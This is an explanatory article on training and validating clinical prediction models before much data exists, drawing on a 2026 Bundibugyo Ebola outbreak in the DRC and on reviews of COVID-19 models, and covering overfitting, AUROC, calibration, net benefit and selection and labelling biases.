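# Training and validating machine-learning models for emerging infectious diseases before large representative datasets exist

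## What data exist in the first months of an outbreak

An emerging infectious disease is one that is new in people, as COVID-19 was in late 2019, or a known disease that suddenly starts to spread, so few patient records exist. Hospitals have to decide whom to test, whom to isolate and whom to watch most closely, often before any of their staff have treated a case. Machine-learning models, which are computer programs that use the records of past patients to make predictions about new ones, offer some help with these decisions. But in the first months of an outbreak there are hardly any past patients, and they may not resemble later ones.

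### Clinical models and how to judge them

A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient has the disease now. Its predictors are facts that staff can collect at the bedside or in an ordinary laboratory, such as age, fever or a blood count. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Dengue Infection Using Clinical and Hematological Data* (2026) compares diagnostic models for dengue in Bangladesh. A prognostic model estimates what will happen to the patient, such as death within 30 days. Both kinds can also use images. For example, a model might estimate from a chest X-ray whether a patient has COVID-19 or will need a ventilator.

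Logistic regression, one of the oldest techniques, shows how such a model works, and researchers still use it, as in *A Logistic Regression Model to Predict Malaria Severity in Children* (2026). The model gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the patient, and converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). In an invented model that predicts death, the sum starts at −2, rises by 2 if the patient is confused, and rises by 1 if the patient is over 50. A lucid young adult has a sum of −2 and a 12% risk of death, while a confused 60-year-old has a sum of 1 and a 73% risk. Training searches for the weights that bring these risks closest to the actual outcomes of the patients in the development data. A neural network that reads X-rays may have millions of weights instead of three, but its training has the same goal.

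Validation is a test of the finished model on patients whose outcomes the researchers know. In internal validation these patients come from the development data, by resampling or because the researchers held some of them back. In external validation they come from another place, time or setting. (Engineers also use the word for tuning a model during training, a different matter.)

Researchers need the test because a model can overfit, meaning it learns chance patterns in a small dataset that do not recur in new patients. For example, a dataset might contain ten patients, five of whom died, and a thousand yes-or-no facts about each patient. If the facts have nothing to do with the disease and each is as random as a coin toss, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A model that relies on that fact will be right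 about all ten patients but no better than chance on new ones. Such matches are even more likely with X-rays, which have far more than a thousand pixels.

Two measures describe how good the predictions are. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the C index for a yes-or-no outcome. The AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient with the outcome. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a model gave risks of 80% and 40% to two patients who died, and 60%, 30% and 10% to three who survived, it misranked one of the six pairs (40% against 60%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

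Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted 30% risk of death will die. Halving all five risks in the example above would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But a hospital that reserves close monitoring for patients with a predicted risk above 50% would then monitor none of the five instead of two. Models can become miscalibrated in this way during an outbreak because the share of patients who die can change from month to month.

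### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

Bundibugyo virus belongs to the same group as the better-known Zaire species of Ebola virus and causes similar symptoms: fever, vomiting, diarrhoea and sometimes bleeding. Scientists first identified it in Uganda in 2007, and it caused another outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. The Straits Times' *As Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak rages, knowledge gaps still challenge response* (2026) reports roughly 200 cases across the two outbreaks. These totals are uncertain. *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (Boatemaa, Osei and Forkuo, 2026) gives 131 confirmed, probable and suspected cases for the Ugandan outbreak in one passage and 192 suspected cases in another. The clinical study it cites from that outbreak describes 26 hospital patients. Nineteen years after the virus was identified, there was still very little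 data for training a model on it.

The earliest known patient of the 2026 outbreak, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the DRC. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that the test available in the provincial capital, Bunia, detected only the Zaire species of ebolavirus and came back negative, so the samples had to go to the national laboratory in Kinshasa. That laboratory found the virus on 14 May, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, count 20 days from first symptoms to first laboratory detection.

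The count then rose quickly. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) collected the DRC's official situation reports, in which confirmed cases went from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July. *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* (Mugisha, Niyibizi and colleagues, 2026) dates the thousandth case to 24 June. But the World Health Organization (WHO) had already reported that milestone in *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), with data up to 21 June, and the newsletter outbreaknewstoday (2026) relayed a health ministry figure of 1,155 for 24 June. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a bulletin reissued every few weeks under much the same title, put the DRC's total at 5,794 on 26 August, and the issue for 6 October put it at 8,728. WHO's latest count, for 2 December, is 12,550 confirmed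 cases and 6,209 deaths in 69 health zones (the districts of the Congolese health system).

Early case counts were a poor guide to later ones. Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted four growth curves to the data up to mid-July. The Gompertz curve, an S-shape that flattens slowly, fitted best, but when they refitted it to four shorter stretches of the same data, it underestimated the 14 July total every time. Their scenarios for 14 January 2027, which they described as highly uncertain, ranged from about 2,435 to 10,839 cases. The actual count had passed the top of that range by 2 December.

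### From a confirmed case to a usable record

Mwenebitu and colleagues define a confirmed case as a person with a positive genetic test from the national laboratory or one of its mobile units. One positive sample is enough to confirm a case, but a record is usable for modelling only if it includes the predictors, measured at the point in the illness when the model would have to make its prediction, and the patient's outcome. The modeller also needs access to the file and permission to use it, through the patient's consent or an ethics committee's waiver.

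In the first months of an outbreak, predictors are the first data to go missing. Akem and Oben report that six of the 125 confirmed cases on 27 May were "samples without forms", positive results with no paperwork to link them even to a health zone. On 1 July, 17 cases had no health zone, according to WHO (2026). By autumn, deaths outside treatment centres were causing a larger loss of data. Of the 372 deaths reported between WHO's bulletins of late September and early October, 264 happened in communities and 108 in treatment centres. Most of those 264 people probably have no bedside measurements, so a model that predicts death from a patient's condition on admission cannot learn from them. Where staff did collect clinical data, they collected a respectable amount. The Straits Times describes a study by the national laboratory of symptoms in 505 confirmed cases, published on 24 June, when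 the ministry's total stood at 1,155. The study is probably Akilimali, Ebengo and colleagues' *Clinical Characteristics of Patients Infected with Bundibugyo Virus, DRC 2026*.

Outcomes lag because patients take time to recover or die. WHO (2026) reported 896 confirmed cases in the DRC on 17 June. Of these patients, 232 had died, 78 had recovered, and the remaining 586 had no recorded outcome. The following table shows the same subtraction for later dates.

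| Date (2026) | Confirmed, DRC | Died | Recovered | Neither recorded | Share with neither | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 896 | 232 | 78 | 586 | 65% | WHO |
| 24 June | 1,155 | 304 | 138 | 713 | 62% | outbreaknewstoday |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 | 213 | 795 | 54% | WHO |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 377 | 900 | 43% | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 3,512 | 2,829 | 23% | WHO |

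The faster an outbreak grows, the smaller the share of its patients whose outcomes are known. If cases double every T days and an outcome takes D days to reach the records, the patients with a known outcome today are roughly those who were cases D days ago, or 2^(−D/T) of all cases so far. With a delay of 20 days, that share is 25% when cases double every 10 days and 71% when they double every 40 days. The same delay distorts early estimates of the death rate.

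Some recorded outcomes are also assigned to the wrong people. On 18 July, the public case list behind Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) held 2,365 confirmed cases across the DRC, Uganda and France, mostly with little individual detail. When officials report a death without identifying the person, the list's curators assign it to the most recent case in that health zone that has no outcome yet. They disclose this method, which is reasonable for counting deaths by report date. But a prognostic model trained on the list could learn that a 20-year-old died when the person who died was 60. When the curators have no better information, they also enter the report date as the date of death, which makes "death within 30 days" unreliable as an outcome.

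Permission and access are harder to quantify. Akem and Oben used only public, aggregated figures, so they did not seek ethical approval, but nobody can train a patient-level model on such figures. Clinical trials are where staff usually obtain consent and measure every patient on a schedule. The first treatment trial of this outbreak opened enrolment on 2 July (WHO, *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial*, 2026), when the DRC already had about 1,460 confirmed cases. Mugisha and colleagues report that data sharing between the DRC and Uganda has been sporadic and that case definitions vary between the two countries.

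Some models don't need patient records. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) uses case reports, population movements and geographic data to forecast which health zones the virus will reach next. In one-week forecasts, 83.3% of the newly affected zones were among the ten it ranked highest. Counts by place and date are enough case data for such forecasts, but they don't help a nurse judge whether a patient with a fever has Ebola or malaria.

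### Too few patients, the wrong mix, and nobody to test on

Anyone who builds a clinical model early in an outbreak has too few patients to work with. On 27 May the DRC had 17 confirmed deaths, so a model predicting death would have had 17 examples of that outcome. A diagnostic model must also learn from people who turned out not to have the disease, and outbreak reporting tends not to keep track of them. Global.health could follow suspected cases by health zone only up to 27 May, when there were 906; after that, situation reports gave totals by province or for the whole country.

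Another problem is that the first patients rarely resemble those on whom a model will be used. Of the 125 cases confirmed by 27 May, 88% were in Ituri and 16 were health workers. Confirmed cases were also a small share of infections. Akem and Oben cite modelling from Imperial College London that put the true number of cases by 17 May at perhaps 400 to 800. Patients who reach a treatment centre tend to arrive late because the illness starts mildly. A doctor whose organisation runs several centres told Reuters that more than half were at an advanced stage. Death rates can also differ greatly between places. *Field Investigation of the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BDBV) Outbreak* reports that, as of 10 July, 89 of 384 confirmed patients (23%) had died in Rwampara, in Ituri, and 45 of 67 (67%) in Katwa, in North Kivu. Late detection may explain much of the gap, but a model calibrated in Rwampara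 would still have badly underestimated the risk in Katwa.

There are also few independent patients to test on. In early July there were 21 confirmed cases outside the DRC, 20 in Uganda and one in France, and most of the Ugandan patients had caught the virus in the DRC. Two of the 20 Ugandan patients died. An AUROC for death computed on those 20 would rest on 36 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. If the model ranked one of the two deaths above only half the survivors, the AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.75. Patients from the 2007 and 2012 outbreaks are independent, but there are few of them and their care was different. North Kivu, which had 165 cases on 10 July compared with Ituri's 1,705, was the closest to a separate test population, but it was under the same emergency response.

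These shortages ease with time, and by December some 9,700 Congolese patients had a recorded outcome. But the need for a diagnostic model is greatest at the start. In late April and early May, no laboratory in Ituri had a test that could find the virus, whose early symptoms resemble those of malaria, and there was not one confirmed case to train a model on. On 27 May, 126 of the 774 samples collected were still waiting for a test, so a reliable estimate of who was infected would have shown staff whom to isolate first. Testing has since expanded, and a diagnostic model adds less when laboratory results come quickly. Some need remains, because the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones at the start of December, and the community deaths of the autumn suggest that many patients are still found late or not at all. A model that arrives after six months can still be useful to them.

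## Deciding whether a model is needed and what it must beat

A prediction changes a patient's care only if somebody acts differently because of it. Before anyone collects records, the people planning a model have to settle which decision it would inform, who makes that decision and when. A Bundibugyo treatment centre has at least two candidates. At the gate, a diagnostic model could help a nurse decide whether a patient with a fever goes to the isolation ward. Inside, a prognostic model could help a doctor with more confirmed patients than closely monitored beds decide who gets a bed. Each model would have to beat an alternative, since the nurse could wait for a laboratory test and the doctor could give the beds to the patients with the most virus in their blood.

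Developers often skip this step. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed COVID-19 models as they appeared, with four updates, the last in 2022. Most of the prognostic models were for hospital patients with a confirmed infection, but the papers often did not make clear when during a patient's stay staff should use them. For 387 of 593 models (65%), the developers did not specify the period that the prediction covered, and a risk of death over an unspecified period is of little use to a doctor deciding who gets a bed that night.

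### A laboratory test as the rival

Training a diagnostic model for a new disease requires data from patients whom a laboratory test has already classified as infected or uninfected. Unless developers use data from a related disease, they cannot build the model until that test exists. From then on, the model is useful only while the test it would replace remains scarce or slow.

In the 2026 outbreak that period was short in some places and long in others. Akem and Oben date the first positive results, from eight of 13 samples, to 14 May. Eight days later, according to the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF Access) briefing *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention recommended three tests for full laboratories and one for smaller sites. The DRC already had a suitable portable machine, RadiOne, acquired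 for mpox. WHO Africa's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response* reports that the machines gave results in under an hour and that daily capacity in Bunia and Mongbwalu rose from 30 to 80 tests. In those two towns, a diagnostic model would have been useful for a few weeks at most.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* records that there was still no approved point-of-care test for the virus at the end of June. Treatment centres were already using RadiOne while the national laboratory and its partners measured its accuracy. WHO (2026) put the first molecular test on its Emergency Use Listing, a fast-track quality review, on 2 July. MSF Access adds that machines for molecular testing need stable electricity, trained staff and protective equipment, and that the strip tests designed for the Zaire species perform too poorly on other species to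 guide triage. A remote clinic without these resources might still want a model, which can weigh clinical signs better than a tired nurse. But the model would be hard to build because it would have only the same signs to work with, and *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (2026) points out that clinical assessment cannot reliably separate the disease from other fevers common in the region.

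Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that the failure in Ituri was one of deployment, because tests for the virus existed but were not in place. Nuzzo wants governments to fund tests that cover whole families of viruses and to arrange their validation before an outbreak. Although the article is about tests, its argument also counts against relying on diagnostic models, because better preparation would shorten the wait for a test and therefore the time in which a model is needed.

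The same happened with COVID-19. Wynants and colleagues collected 731 models or validations, of which 125 were diagnostic. Of those, 75 used medical images, a group that Roberts and colleagues reviewed separately. The final update of the Wynants review left out diagnostic models because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. A hospital that began collecting records in March 2020 therefore had perhaps six months to build, evaluate and use a diagnostic model. The period was longer where tests stayed scarce, but few developers could have known in advance how long it would be.

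Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested whether a recording of a voice or cough could reveal an infection. They found 93 papers supporting the idea, 44 of which reported performance above 0.90. They then gathered recordings from 67,842 people in the United Kingdom with laboratory results, 23,514 of them positive, and their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.846. But most of the people they recruited through the national testing programme had taken a test because they felt ill, so symptoms and infection were much more closely linked among the volunteers than in the general population. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting that somebody sounded unwell. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.619.

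They then compared the classifier with a questionnaire on a test group built to resemble the general population. A model that used only questionnaire answers, such as symptoms and age, scored 0.757, the audio classifier scored 0.733, and the two combined scored 0.787. They also converted these results into infections prevented, minus a penalty for isolating healthy people. By that measure, adding audio to the questionnaire helped in some settings but not in others.

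### What hundreds of prognostic models amounted to

Prognostic models stay useful longer than diagnostic ones, because a positive test does not show who will later need oxygen. After setting the diagnostic models aside, Wynants and colleagues had 606 entries, 381 of them new models and 225 external validations of existing ones. They used a standard checklist covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis to rate each entry's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in the study made the model look better than it would be in practice. The risk was high for 545 entries (90%), unclear for 32 and low for only 29 (5%).

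The analysis was usually at fault. In 408 entries (67%) there were too few patients, which sample-size formulas can prevent. Half of the new models were trained on 414 patients or fewer. In 338 entries (56%) the researchers evaluated performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, in 290 (48%) they mishandled missing data, and in 250 (41%) they did not properly account for overfitting. Some of these problems were avoidable even in an emergency, since 151 entries (25%) had sound data and were flawed only in the analysis.

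The C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 among new models with a low risk of bias, and from 0.56 to 0.78 among external validations with a low risk of bias. The two ranges describe mostly different models, so the gap does not reliably measure how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. It does suggest that a C index above 0.8 from the developers' own study is suspect until others reproduce it.

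Eight models passed the assessment by Wynants and colleagues. Four, under the name QCovid, estimate the risk of admission or death for men and women in the general population of the United Kingdom. The PRIEST score triages patients in emergency departments, the ISARIC4C Deterioration model and Carr's model predict which inpatients will get worse, and Xie's model predicts death in hospital. QCovid underestimated the danger for high-risk people until its developers recalibrated it, and the calibration of the two deterioration models varied between settings. Wynants and colleagues also did not check whether each model did better than a measurement that staff already had.

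### Oxygen saturation, age and an early warning score

That comparison comes from *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020), which supplied all 22 of the low-risk external validations in the review. The study included 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London with COVID-19 between February and April 2020. Of these, 115 (28%) died, and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen. The researchers rebuilt 22 models from their original papers and applied each one to measurements taken at admission. Seventeen models were specific to COVID-19, and five were older scores for hospital patients in general.

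One of the older scores was NEWS2, which British hospitals use to spot any patient who is getting worse. Nurses give points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and a high total calls for a doctor. A panel of clinicians chose the points by consensus, so the score needed no COVID-19 records at all. The researchers also tested single measurements on their own. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

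| Model or measurement | What it uses | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Bedside signs | Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) |
| Carr's model | NEWS2, age, four blood measures | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) |
| Oxygen saturation alone | One reading | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| Xie's model | Age, oxygen saturation, two blood measures | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.69–0.82) |
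| Age alone | Date of birth | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| Yan's model | Three blood measures | Death | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |

Xie's model, one of the eight that Wynants and colleagues singled out, ranked patients no better than age alone did. The models that gave probabilities were also badly calibrated. The worst overstated the odds of deterioration roughly 70-fold, probably in part because its developers had used a broader definition of severe disease. Gupta and colleagues recalibrated all the models to the London patients before comparing their usefulness for decisions, a correction that a hospital using the published formula would not have had. Even so, none was consistently better than oxygen saturation for predicting deterioration or age for predicting death.

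With 411 patients, the confidence intervals extend about 0.05 on either side, so the study could have missed a model that was truly better by 0.02 or 0.03. The researchers chose the strongest of five single measurements as the baseline using the same patients, which slightly inflates its apparent performance. Xie's model needs lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage, but the hospital had measured it in only 183 patients, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. They could not test models that needed CT scans or models whose formulas the developers had not published. Data from one hospital also cannot show how results vary between hospitals. Age, for example, distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients well in a ward with a wide mix of ages but poorly in one where nearly everyone is over 75.

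Gupta and colleagues note that all of the new models came from single-centre data. They ask future developers to pool data from several hospitals, include all eligible patients, publish the full formula, and compare their models with existing scores and with single measurements. Gupta later led the development of the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, which used data from patients across the United Kingdom and became one of the eight.

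A study at a second hospital gives partial support. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* (Maestre-Muñiz, Arias and Lucendo, 2022) tested 25 models on up to 444 patients in Tomelloso, a town in central Spain. The 71 models in its wider review had reported AUROCs from 0.71 to 1. In Tomelloso, the 25 tested models had AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81 according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 0.65 as the lowest), and the highest figure is based on only 84 patients. The study did not test age alone, so it confirms that published performance drops in a new hospital but not that a single measurement predicts as well as a model. The paper also concludes that the best model may be one that each hospital develops for itself, but few hospitals have enough patients for that in the first months of an outbreak.

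### Net benefit

Net benefit shows whether more patients would get the right care, which a difference in AUROC, such as 0.78 against 0.76, does not. It counts the patients whom a model flags correctly and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much harm a false alarm does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and recommends that every study report a measure of this kind alongside the AUROC and a calibration plot.

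The weight comes from the threshold, the predicted risk p at which the decision maker is undecided between acting and not acting. Suppose that acting on a patient who would otherwise die brings a gain G, and that acting on one who would survive anyway brings a harm H. At the threshold the two balance, so p × G = (1 − p) × H, and the harm of one false alarm is p/(1 − p) of the gain from one correct alarm. A doctor whose threshold is 20% is accepting four false alarms for each death that the model catches. Gupta and colleagues write the result as:

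net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have the outcome.

If 28% of 1,000 patients die, as in London, a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.55 at a threshold of 20% flags 238 of the 280 who die and 324 of the 720 who survive. Its net benefit is (238 − 324/4)/1,000, or 0.157. The sensitivity and specificity are invented for this example.

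| Strategy | Flagged, of 280 who die | Flagged, of 720 who survive | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.55) | 238 | 324 | 0.157 |
| Age alone (0.84, 0.54) | 235 | 331 | 0.152 |
| Treat everyone | 280 | 720 | 0.10 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the model and age are clearly better than treating everyone. The model's advantage over age is about 0.005, equivalent to identifying five more of the patients who will die, per 1,000 patients, with no extra false alarms. Whether that gain justifies using the model depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as the blood tests the model needs and the time staff spend entering data. The invented figures are realistic in size. In Tomelloso, 80% of the patients who died had scored more than 8 points on the 4C Mortality Score, a British model, and the specificity at that cutoff was 56%.

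Thresholds differ between doctors and between decisions. An extra round of observations takes little effort and justifies a low threshold, whereas giving a patient the last ventilator calls for a high one. Researchers therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, advise recommending a model only if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Gupta and colleagues applied this standard for thresholds up to 50%, and no model met it. Poor calibration lowers net benefit because it puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

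### What a Bundibugyo model would have to beat

The obvious single measurement for Ebola is viral load. The usual laboratory test copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until the machine detects it. The number of cycles this takes, called the Ct value, is lower when there is more virus in the blood. *Ebola Virus Disease, Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2014*, a study of an outbreak of the Zaire species, found that Ct at admission was the best predictor of death. Each additional cycle was associated with a probability of death about four percentage points lower.

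Bearnot, Mbong and colleagues (2024), in *Derivation and Internal Validation of a Mortality Prognostication Machine Learning Model*, studied 310 adults with Ebola (Zaire species) admitted to a treatment centre in Mangina, North Kivu, between December 2018 and January 2020. A logistic regression on age and Ct alone predicted death with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding blood chemistry from the first two days raised it to 0.84, but staff chose which patients to test and tested only 100, so part of the gain may reflect who was tested. AUROCs for later days were higher, at 0.94 and 0.96, but they rest on 84 and 69 patients and come too late for a decision at admission.

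A model may be most useful for patients with intermediate viral loads. *Identification of Host Gene Transcripts by Machine Learning* (2026) covers 15 such patients. Ct, a proxy for viral load, predicted the outcome correctly for ten of them on its own and for 14 when combined with the activity of one human gene. The researchers tried several genes on these few patients, and some did worse than Ct, so the four additional correct predictions are weak evidence that the gene helps.

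The Mangina data also allow a net benefit calculation. Of the patients in that group, 46.5% died, and 73.8% of those who died had a high viral load (a Ct of 22 or less), compared with 21.8% of the survivors. At a threshold of 20%, acting only on patients with a high viral load gives a net benefit of 0.314, while acting on everyone gives 0.331. At a threshold of 50%, acting only on patients with a high viral load is better, with a net benefit of 0.227 compared with −0.070 for acting on everyone. When a disease kills nearly half of its patients, cheap and harmless care such as fluids and regular checks should go to all of them, and no model is necessary. Sorting patients is useful when the treatment is scarce or risky.

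About half of the confirmed Bundibugyo patients have died, so the calculation would be similar if viral load predicts death as well in this species as it did in Mangina. But MSF Access lists the RadiOne kits as qualitative, meaning they report only whether the virus is present, so centres that rely on them may need a full laboratory to get a usable Ct.

### Reasons not to build, and decisions that cannot wait

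A team should drop a diagnostic model if a test is likely to reach patients before the model does. It should drop a prognostic model if age or viral load predicts nearly as well, or if everyone should get the treatment anyway. A bad model can also do harm, and Wynants and colleagues warn that the urgency of a pandemic may push clinicians and policymakers into using models before anyone has validated them. In the Tomelloso results, one published model, used with its developers' own cut-off, flagged only 22% of the patients who died, so a ward that relied on it to choose whom to watch would have overlooked most of them.

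Some decisions have to be made whether or not a good model exists. *Prognostic Indicators for Ebola Patient Survival* describes how treatment units in West Africa filled beyond capacity at the peak of the epidemic that began in 2013, which forced clinicians to choose among patients. Without a prediction, staff fall back on order of arrival or personal judgement, and usually nobody has measured how well those work either.

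This is a good argument for using some rule, though not necessarily a new model. NEWS2 was available on the first day of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the PRIEST score, one of the eight sounder models, adds age, sex and a patient's usual level of activity to it. An Ebola centre with too few beds could start with age and viral load in the same way. The nurse in Ituri in early May, before the first confirmed case, could use only clinical judgement, a checklist of symptoms and contacts, or a model developed for the Zaire species. Whichever rule staff start with, they can record the measurements behind each decision and what happened to the patient. Anyone proposing a later model would need those records to show that it is better.

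## Collecting the first patient records

During an outbreak, a model learns from whatever records staff manage to keep, and the way those records are collected can distort them. Some faults, such as missing ages, are easy to see. Others are harder to detect. The dataset can look complete, and the model can score well on it because the test patients entered it in the same way as the training patients.

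### Patients who never enter the file

A person appears in a hospital's records only after falling ill, reaching the hospital and convincing staff that they need a test or a bed. This filtering can reverse what a symptom appears to indicate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people arrive at an Ebola treatment centre, and staff admit everyone who has a fever or has been in contact with a known case.

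| Group at the gate | People | Infected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and contact | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Contact only | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Fever only | 400 | 20 | Yes |
| Neither | 520 | 2 | No |

On the ward, 40 of the 440 patients with a fever are infected (9%), compared with 8 of the 40 without one (20%). A model trained on the ward's records without the contact history would learn that a fever halves the risk of infection. At the gate, where the nurse would use the model, a fever raises the risk fivefold, from 1.8% to 9%. Recording contact history would largely correct the error in this example. But nobody can spot the error without comparing the ward's records with a log of everyone who arrived, because the ward's records leave out the 520 people who went home.

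Selection also leaves whole groups and places out of the records. Most of the Bundibugyo deaths reported in the autumn happened outside treatment centres, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) adds that young children were especially affected. Treatment-centre records used to train a prognostic model would therefore include few of the children who died. The treatment trial that began in July had enrolled just over 250 confirmed patients by late August, according to WHO, about 4% of the confirmed cases so far. All three participating centres were in Ituri, and none was in North Kivu, which had 775 cases and the highest death ratio of any province (68%).

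Case definitions also affect which patients are recorded, and they can change while staff are still collecting records. Early in an outbreak, a "case" may be anyone with the right symptoms and a known contact. Once laboratories catch up, it may mean only people with a positive test, and wider testing later brings in milder cases. On the day the definition changes, the number of cases or their average age or severity jumps. If the file doesn't include which definition each patient met, a modeller may mistake the jump for a change in the disease.

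### Sixty patients still in hospital

Many patients in an early dataset have no outcome yet. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients, of whom 15 have died, 25 have gone home and 60 are still in bed. Dividing the deaths by all admissions gives a death rate of 15%. Dividing them by the 40 patients whose stay has ended gives 37.5%. If nine of the 60 later die, the final death rate is 24%.

The same choice affects a model's predictions. Counting the 60 as survivors makes the predicted risks too low on average, and dropping them makes the risks too high. The model may also rank patients by risk less accurately. If deaths tend to occur in the first week and recoveries take three weeks, most completed stays in an early dataset end in death, and the few recoveries are among the patients who were least ill. A model trained on these stays learns to distinguish dying patients from barely sick ones,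 which is easier than the task doctors face.

The crude death ratio in the Bundibugyo outbreak (deaths divided by all confirmed cases) was about 25% in late June, according to Mugisha and colleagues, and 48% on 26 August. In the following table, a closed case is one in which the patient has died or recovered. The first row includes Uganda, and the others cover only the DRC.

| Date (2026) | Deaths as a share of all confirmed cases | Deaths as a share of closed cases | Source |
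|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 20% | 79% | WHO |
| 1 July | 31% | 68% | WHO |
| Mid-July | 39% | 68% | WHO |
| 26 August | 48% | 68% | WHO |
| 2 December | 49% | 64% | WHO |

The crude fatality ratio equals the death share among closed cases multiplied by the share of all cases that are closed. Between 1 July and 26 August, the death share among closed cases stayed at 68%, while the share of cases that were closed rose from 46% to 70%. The increase in the closed share accounts for the whole rise in the crude ratio, so these figures are not evidence that the virus became deadlier.

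Still, other changes may have cancelled each other out. WHO was already reporting growing numbers of community deaths in early July. A person found only after death is recorded as a case and a death on the same day, which raises both ratios. Wider testing probably lowered them by finding milder cases. WHO also mentions the periodic clearing of data backlogs, and it was still investigating why the ratio in North Kivu was so high. Centres may also report deaths faster than recoveries, in which case 68% is too high. The December figures establish only that between 49% and 72% of confirmed patients will have died, depending on how many of the open cases end in death.

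The simplest remedy is to fix a period, such as 30 days from admission, and to use only patients admitted at least that long ago. Anyone still in hospital on day 30 then counts as alive at day 30. This excludes most patients during rapid growth, because if cases double every ten days, only one patient in eight was admitted more than 30 days ago. Survival analysis excludes fewer, because it can use a patient admitted 12 days ago as evidence about those 12 days only. But the modeller has to treat discharge as a separate outcome. The usual shortcut treats discharged patients as lost to follow-up, which assumes that they would have died at the same rate as those who stayed and so overestimates the risk of death.

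### Labels from imperfect tests

A diagnostic model learns from test results, which are sometimes wrong. If 300 of 1,000 patients are infected and the test misses one infected patient in five, the records will label 60 infected patients as uninfected. Judged against those records, a model that classified every patient correctly would appear to raise 60 false alarms, while one that reproduced the test's mistakes would appear perfect.

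Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, report that developers of models that read chest X-rays and CT scans for signs of COVID-19 often compared their models with RT-PCR, the standard laboratory test. But the developers had taken their labels from the same test, so the comparison could not show that a model was more accurate than RT-PCR. The time between scan and test was also mostly undocumented, and a patient scanned a week before a positive test may not have been infected on the day of the scan.

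In some studies, developers assigned the labels by looking at the same images the model would read. The model then learns to agree with the people who labeled the images, so its accuracy is not evidence that it can detect infection. Repeat tests on patients who are still suspected of being infected reduce labeling errors, as does having a panel of clinicians decide the final diagnosis without seeing the model's predictors. Both methods require staff to record the date and type of every test.

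### Children as controls, and datasets inside datasets

A diagnostic model also needs data from patients without the disease, and in early 2020 many developers took these data from public image collections. The published review by Roberts and colleagues covers work on such models from January to early October 2020. Their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 were relevant after a first screening and 62 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. None of the models was of potential clinical use. The detailed counts that follow come from the earlier preprint, which had 61 studies.

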